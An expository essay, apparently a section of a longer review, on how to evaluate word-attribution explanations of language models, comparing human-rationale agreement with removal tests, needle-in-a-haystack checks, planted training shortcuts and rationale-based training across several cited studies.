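Newer models may also become better at explaining themselves. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked two models to summarize texts and rank parts of each text by their importance to the summary. They compared these rankings with those from MExGen, their family of attribution methods, by removing the top-ranked parts and measuring how much the summary changed. For Granite-3.3, a small model, the best MExGen method scored 19.0 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5 on one set of news articles. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the scores on another set were 14.1 and 13.5 respectively. The removal test could detect this improvement, whereas agreement with human highlights could have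 risen for other reasons.

### Explanations are for people

Someone could also accept all of this but object that it doesn't matter. People are the ones who read explanations, so perhaps an explanation serves its purpose if they find it convincing or useful.

Jacovi and Goldberg answer the point about usefulness by imagining a system that highlights random nouns and other meaningful words when its answer is right, and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions. The system is useful, but its highlights don't show how it reached its answers.

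In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the person giving an explanation often wants to persuade, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. Training a model's explanations to be plausible makes its mistakes harder to notice, so they consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem.

One of their examples shows how human rationales can contribute to this. In an imaginary system, one part selects words from a film review and a second part judges the review from those words alone. The developers trained the selector to imitate human rationales. The review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It then passes on only the word "disappointed",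 which is enough for the second part to classify the review as negative too.

A reader would find that highlight reasonable and might mark the same word. It also meets a common definition of faithfulness, because the second part received only that word. But the judgement would change if the film were about Hawaii.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the pattern of highlights in real systems of this kind could carry hidden information. They trained another model to predict the systems' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without showing it the words. On news articles with four possible topics, the model was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this shows only that the systems could have used the positions, not that they did.

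People attribute an intention to highlighted words, which Jacovi and Goldberg call social attribution. Some readers take the words as a summary on which the model based its decision, and others as evidence it found afterwards. An explanation has to be true under the interpretation its readers will give it. Studies of how people read highlights are therefore necessary, but agreement between the highlights and the words people would have chosen doesn't show how people interpret them.

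One proposed alternative is for the model to decide first from the full text. A separate step then selects words and checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers can treat the selected words as supporting evidence, but not as a complete list of what the model used.

### Removal tests can favour a method too

Tests that don't rely on human ratings aren't neutral either. Ju and colleagues point out that tests such as comprehensiveness are themselves a kind of attribution method. If the experimenter deletes only one word, the test is the same as leave-one-out. A high score may therefore show only that an explanation agrees with another attribution method.

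One study compared three methods on short film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes words, Marg replaces them with likely alternatives, and HEDGE replaces the words around them with a padding token. The study then changed the kind of edit used in the test. Higher scores are better in all of the results.

| Edit used in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the highest-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
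| Replace the highest-ranked words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad the lowest-ranked words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method came first when the test made edits similar to the method's own. The same advantage may have helped LIME in the ERASER results, since LIME and comprehensiveness both remove words. It may also have helped MExGen against the models' own rankings.

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods. That seems too strict when someone wants to know the effect of a particular edit. If an auditor asks what would happen without a certain sentence, deleting the sentence is the right test, and it is fair to credit a method for predicting the result.

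*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of faithfulness, which does not use human labels. An attribution is faithful only for a given model, set of edits and margin of error. Its scores must predict the effects of the edits within that margin, and the model's training must have prepared it for the edited inputs, which rules out the strange texts that worried Hase and colleagues.

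### Who still uses human ratings

Recent surveys and evaluations mostly use human rationales to measure plausibility, but test faithfulness separately. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) review explanation methods on both qualities and warn that the tension between them is greater for language models than for simpler models. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) favours systematic interventions over subjective assessment.

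The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still calls human highlights by the older term "ground-truth explanations", although it uses them only to score plausibility. A reader who sees the phrase elsewhere could easily take it to mean the truth about the model.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uses agreement with human annotations as a proxy for plausibility alone. It compares highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but with a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people. Combining the two into a single score would hide that trade-off.

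*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also measures plausibility and faithfulness separately, comparing explanations with reference texts for plausibility and changing the input for faithfulness. A good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness in this paper, because both scores measure how closely the new output matches the original. DeYoung and colleagues define the scores so that a good explanation has the reverse, so readers need to check each paper's definitions. On one measure of similarity, the models' own explanations did badly, because removing the sentences they named changed the output less than keeping only those sentences.

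Human ratings come closest to measuring faithfulness when researchers ask people how well an explanation describes a model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which of two explanations better showed how a model had produced a summary. Participants preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, both of which are MExGen methods (p = 0.011). Yet the two scored almost equally, at 13.6 and 13.8, in removal tests on the same model and type of article.

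The participants also rated explanations based on the similarity of output texts above those based on the model's probabilities, by 57% to 35%. The probability-based explanations had performed well in the removal tests, whichever measure the researchers used. The paper presents the user study as support for its automated results, but on these two comparisons the ratings showed differences that the tests had not shown, or had shown in the opposite direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures how well people think a method explains the model, and that the automated tests measure faithfulness more directly.

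## Checks that do not rest on human ratings, and what ratings are good for

To test an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know which words influenced the model. They can create them by writing prompts whose output depends on one word, by hiding a fact in a long text, or by training a model to rely on a planted signal.

### Prompts with a known key word

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tested LIME on their 20 prompts with a known key word, such as "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, LIME ranked the key word first in 60% of the prompts, compared with 90% for the ZIP score. LIME often ranked a nearby word higher, such as "Print" in "Print the digits 123" or "the" in "Enter the word tomato".

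ZIP also beat LIME on the other three models, by between 15 and 45 percentage points. Some of its successes were ties, which the experimenters counted as correct. With GPT-3.5, for example, "word" and "tomato" had the same score. If ties don't count, ZIP's result for GPT-3.5 drops from 100% to 85%, which is still far ahead of LIME.

The experimenters designed each task so that the right output repeats the key word, and they ran edited prompts to check that the word influenced the model. "Say the word blue" produced "Blue", and "Repeat the term glass" produced "Glass". If the model had answered "Green" whatever the prompt asked for, these runs would have shown that the key word had no influence. So although people chose the key words, the evidence that those words influenced the model comes from the task design and the model's outputs, rather than from someone's guess about an existing prompt.

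The test still relies on human judgement, because it assumes that no other word matters as much. When the experimenters deleted "Print" from "Print the digits 123", GPT-4o mini answered "One", and when they changed "word" to "letter" in "Display the word circle", it answered "O". LIME was therefore not clearly wrong about the model when it chose "Print". The test also suits ZIP, which can replace words, while LIME only deletes them. Replacing "green" with "blue" is bound to change the output of a model that follows the instruction.

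The larger limitation is that these prompts only require the model to copy a word. "Let's think step-by-step" contains no answer to copy, so a method could find every copied word and still rank the words of that prompt badly.

### Facts hidden in long texts

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, one fact is hidden in a long, irrelevant text and the model has to find it. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test attribution methods. In one prompt, the hidden fact is that the password for "the zone of Hagazin" is "Yin", and the surrounding text is about matters such as taking earplugs to an island. The place is invented, so the model can't have learned the password in training.

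The experimenters first confirm that the model answers "Yin". They then use an attribution method to score every token for its contribution to that answer, and calculate

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of the system prompt, hidden message and question}}{\text{total score of all tokens}}$$

The hit ratio is 100% if the method gives no score to the irrelevant text. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, the best of six existing methods reached 5.6% for Mistral-7B and 5.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model, so about 95% of the total score went to irrelevant text. The experimenters' own method, ABO, looks for the tokens that make the answer more likely when the model's attention to them is increased. It reached about 15% for both models.

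These figures make the methods look worse than they are, because thousands of small scores can make up most of the total even if the right tokens are at the top of the ranking. Only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens counted as relevant, so a method that scored all tokens equally would have a hit ratio of 0.72%. The method with a hit ratio of 5.6% scored the average relevant token about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one. In 1,000-token prompts, the same method had a hit ratio of 20.4%, but the average relevant token scored only about 3.3 times as high. The method therefore separated the two kinds of token better in the longer prompts, although its hit ratio was much lower.

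Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the rankings are useful. They deleted the lowest-scoring 90% of the tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about them. The model answered 65.1% of the questions correctly when ABO scored the tokens, 56.0% when the best existing method did, and 3.6% when every token had the same score, so the ranking contained no information.

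The password test assumes that the surrounding text has no influence, but a correct answer doesn't establish this. Deleting some of that text could still make "Yin" slightly more or less likely. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, their test also mainly covers retrieving facts, and methods may perform differently when a model has to reason.

### Shortcuts planted in training

Models sometimes learn shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, some film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted their own shortcuts and tested whether attribution methods could find them.

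They copied some of the training texts, inserted invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and labelled each copy according to a rule about those tokens, whatever the text said. They tried three rules:

- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- The order of two tokens determines the label.

They then tested the models on new texts labelled by the same rule. Models trained with the planted examples got at least 99.7% of them right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Since nothing else in the texts predicted the labels, the first group must have used the planted tokens.

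The table shows the share of planted tokens that three methods ranked at the top, averaged over three datasets and three rules. BERT and LSTM are two older kinds of language model. "Gradient size" scores a word by how sensitive the output is to it, and "gradient times input" multiplies that sensitivity by the model's representation of the word.

| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 98% | 61% |
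| Gradient times input | 44% | 82% |
| LIME | 83% | 85% |

Gradient size was the best of the three methods for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. A method that works well on one model may therefore fail on another, although Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once. Performance also depended on the rule that determined the label. Gradient times input always found the planted token for the LSTM when the rule used one token, but on long film reviews it found only 35% of the tokens when the rule required two.

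*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, recommends experiments with planted shortcuts because they establish what a model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot do. People still choose the shortcut, but accuracy on the new texts shows whether the model learned it.

The experiment can't show which words influence a model that someone else has already trained. It also tests only strong influences, because the planted tokens determined almost every answer. A method that finds them could still miss a word that changes a probability by a few percentage points.

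### Keeping the same number of words

When researchers cannot retrain a model, they usually have to rely on removal tests, which can be unfair in a less obvious way. The random blanking test that Huang and Chan examined keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. If the model's output hardly changes, researchers take this as a sign that the scores identified the right words.

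A method that gives high scores to most words will keep more of the text, and that alone will usually make the output change less. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got 0.132 on the test, where higher is better. Four methods based on gradients kept between 18 and 21 words and got 0.086 to 0.089. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words and got 0.138.

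To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to the same power, α, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of word *i*, *m* is the number of words and *π* is the share of words to keep. Suppose two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53. If α is 0.5, the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.7. The order of the words stays the same, but the test now keeps 70% of them on average. Every method can be adjusted to keep the same share.

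After this correction, random scores had the lowest average for both models tested. In the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words and looks for a large change, random scores still beat two or three of the eight methods. Most methods beat random scores only when the share *π* was above half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the top words wrongly.

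The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it doesn't reveal which words the model used, and the edited inputs still contain blanked-out words.

*Did the Model Use That?* applies its removal test separately to each model, so the same piece of information can count as influential for one model and not for another.

### Combining relevance with influence

None of these tests uses people's judgements of which words are important. Such judgements are more useful for deciding whether a model *should* have used a word. Jiang and colleagues show what these judgements can add to a measurement of influence.

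In one experiment, the words in each GSM8K problem were ranked by their measured influence, and a judge decided whether the response depended on them. One word was then blanked out, and the model answered again. The table shows the accuracy for different choices of blanked-out word.

| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential word | 44.2% | 67.9% |
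| Most influential word judged relevant | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Most influential word judged irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Another word judged irrelevant, chosen at random | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Least influential word judged irrelevant | 74.5% | 86.1% |

Influence alone was a poor guide to what to suppress. Suppressing a random irrelevant word, which uses relevance alone, raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy by 3.3 points. Using both influence and relevance raised it by 8.9 points.

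The 44.2% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The judge must consider the most influential word either relevant or irrelevant, so accuracy after suppressing it should match one of the next two rows, 71.7% or 81.2%. The paper mentions a "numeric guard", which seems to exclude numbers and probably explains the discrepancy. If the guard applied only when a judge was involved, much of the drop to 44.2% came from suppressing numbers, and a simple rule could have prevented it. The 9.5-point difference between 71.7% and 81.2% is therefore better evidence that the judge's decisions were useful.

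The model itself was the judge. It had moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators, but on the slightly different question of whether deleting a word would change the next word. Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy rose a little further when another model was the judge, to 82.7% with GPT-5.6 and 83.0% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A person might do equally well as the judge, but nobody tested this.

The instructions to the judge were also leading. They called common words filler, said that numbers are almost always relevant, and gave four examples that fitted this advice. The judge may have done little more than follow it. Suppressing a fixed list of common words, with no judge and no measurement of influence, raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy to 75.8%. The same list lowered the accuracy of the larger Gemma-3-27B from 91.6% to 86.8%, so suppressing common words isn't reliable on its own. Jiang and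 colleagues did not test neutral instructions.

The 8.9-point gain is also the largest they found. When Qwen-3.5-4B sampled its answers, the gain was 5.5 points on 300 questions. Across five sets of questions, the gain averaged 3.9 points for this model and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the three larger ones. The method may therefore do little for today's best models, which are far more capable than any of these.

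Even so, the experiment shows why a word's influence and its relevance should be considered together. An influential word that seems irrelevant may point to a fault in the model, and the model may have failed to use a relevant word that has little influence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the second possibility. In one problem, 20% of a class of 20 students chose contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students chose jazz, and the rest chose hip-hop. A small reasoning model took 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% had chosen hip-hop. When the experimenters increased the model's attention to the word "remaining", it gave the right answer, 60%.

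They repeated this with 50 problems that the model had apparently misread, choosing the overlooked words by hand, and 45 of the new answers were right. The experimenters did not report results for drawing attention to other words, so some of the improvement may have come from changing the model's attention at all, regardless of which words were chosen. This is still a sensible use of human judgement, because people proposed the words and an experiment tested whether they made a difference.

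### Useful words that look wrong

A word that seems irrelevant can also be good evidence. In online reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review because people mention fit mostly when a part doesn't fit. "Problems" predicts a positive review in some product categories because of phrases such as "without any problems".

In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied how people react to such words. They trained simple classifiers that give each word a fixed weight, which made its influence easy to read off. They then selected words that helped classify new reviews but whose effect people would probably not expect.

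Each of 300 participants judged four of these words, deciding whether each word suggested a positive or negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Without help, they chose the right sentiment 50% of the time and got both answers right 25% of the time, the same rates expected from guessing.

These figures show that a low human rating isn't enough reason to remove a word from a model. A developer who deleted "fit" because it looked like a mistake would make the classifier less accurate. The figures don't show how often people misjudge influential words in general, because the words were selected for being surprising.

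Other participants saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. They gave more correct answers, but did not find the chart significantly more helpful or trustworthy than no information at all. Participants did best when they also saw example reviews or common phrases containing the word. The phrases helped them explain why the word was useful, which the chart did not show.

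Ratings were useful for finding the words that needed such an explanation. In a separate task, participants judged the sentiment of 600 words by intuition alone. Judgements from BART, a language model, correlated with theirs at 0.91, so a developer could use a model to predict which words will puzzle people and reserve human effort for explaining them.

### Training a model on human highlights

Developers can also use human rationales to change which words a model uses. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers to label complete texts correctly, as usual, and at the same time to give the right label a higher score when given only the words people had marked than when given random words from the same text.

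They trained a series of models that balanced the two goals differently, then compared LIME's explanations of each model with the human rationales. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the models they selected. Agreement is measured by AUPRC, as in ERASER. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small language models, and the third is a simple classifier based on word counts.

| Dataset | Measure | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | Word counts |
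|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Accuracy | −0.80 | −0.84 | −9.35 |
| | Agreement | +1.11 | +2.46 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | Accuracy | −0.28 | +0.28 | +0.56 |
| | Agreement | +0.50 | +0.39 | +0.85 |
| Tweets | Accuracy | +0.09 | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| | Agreement | +1.32 | +0.64 | +0.40 |

Agreement with people rose in all nine cases, and accuracy fell in four. The largest gain in agreement came with the largest loss of accuracy, but most of the changes were small. The results may also look better than they should, because the researchers used results on the test data to choose these models. For the two language models, the researchers trained only the final layer on the rationales, which limited how much the models could change.

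This work reopens the disagreement over whether developers should aim for plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider that aim an ethical problem. Resck and colleagues reply that they train the model to decide differently and then explain it with an ordinary method, which is never trained to please people. Their reply answers the worry about persuasive explanations only if the model does rely more on the words people marked.

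Their removal tests had mixed results. The words that LIME ranked highest became more sufficient in most cases, meaning that the models got better at using them alone, which is unsurprising after training on short extracts. But comprehensiveness fell slightly in six of the nine cases, so the models had not become more dependent on those words.
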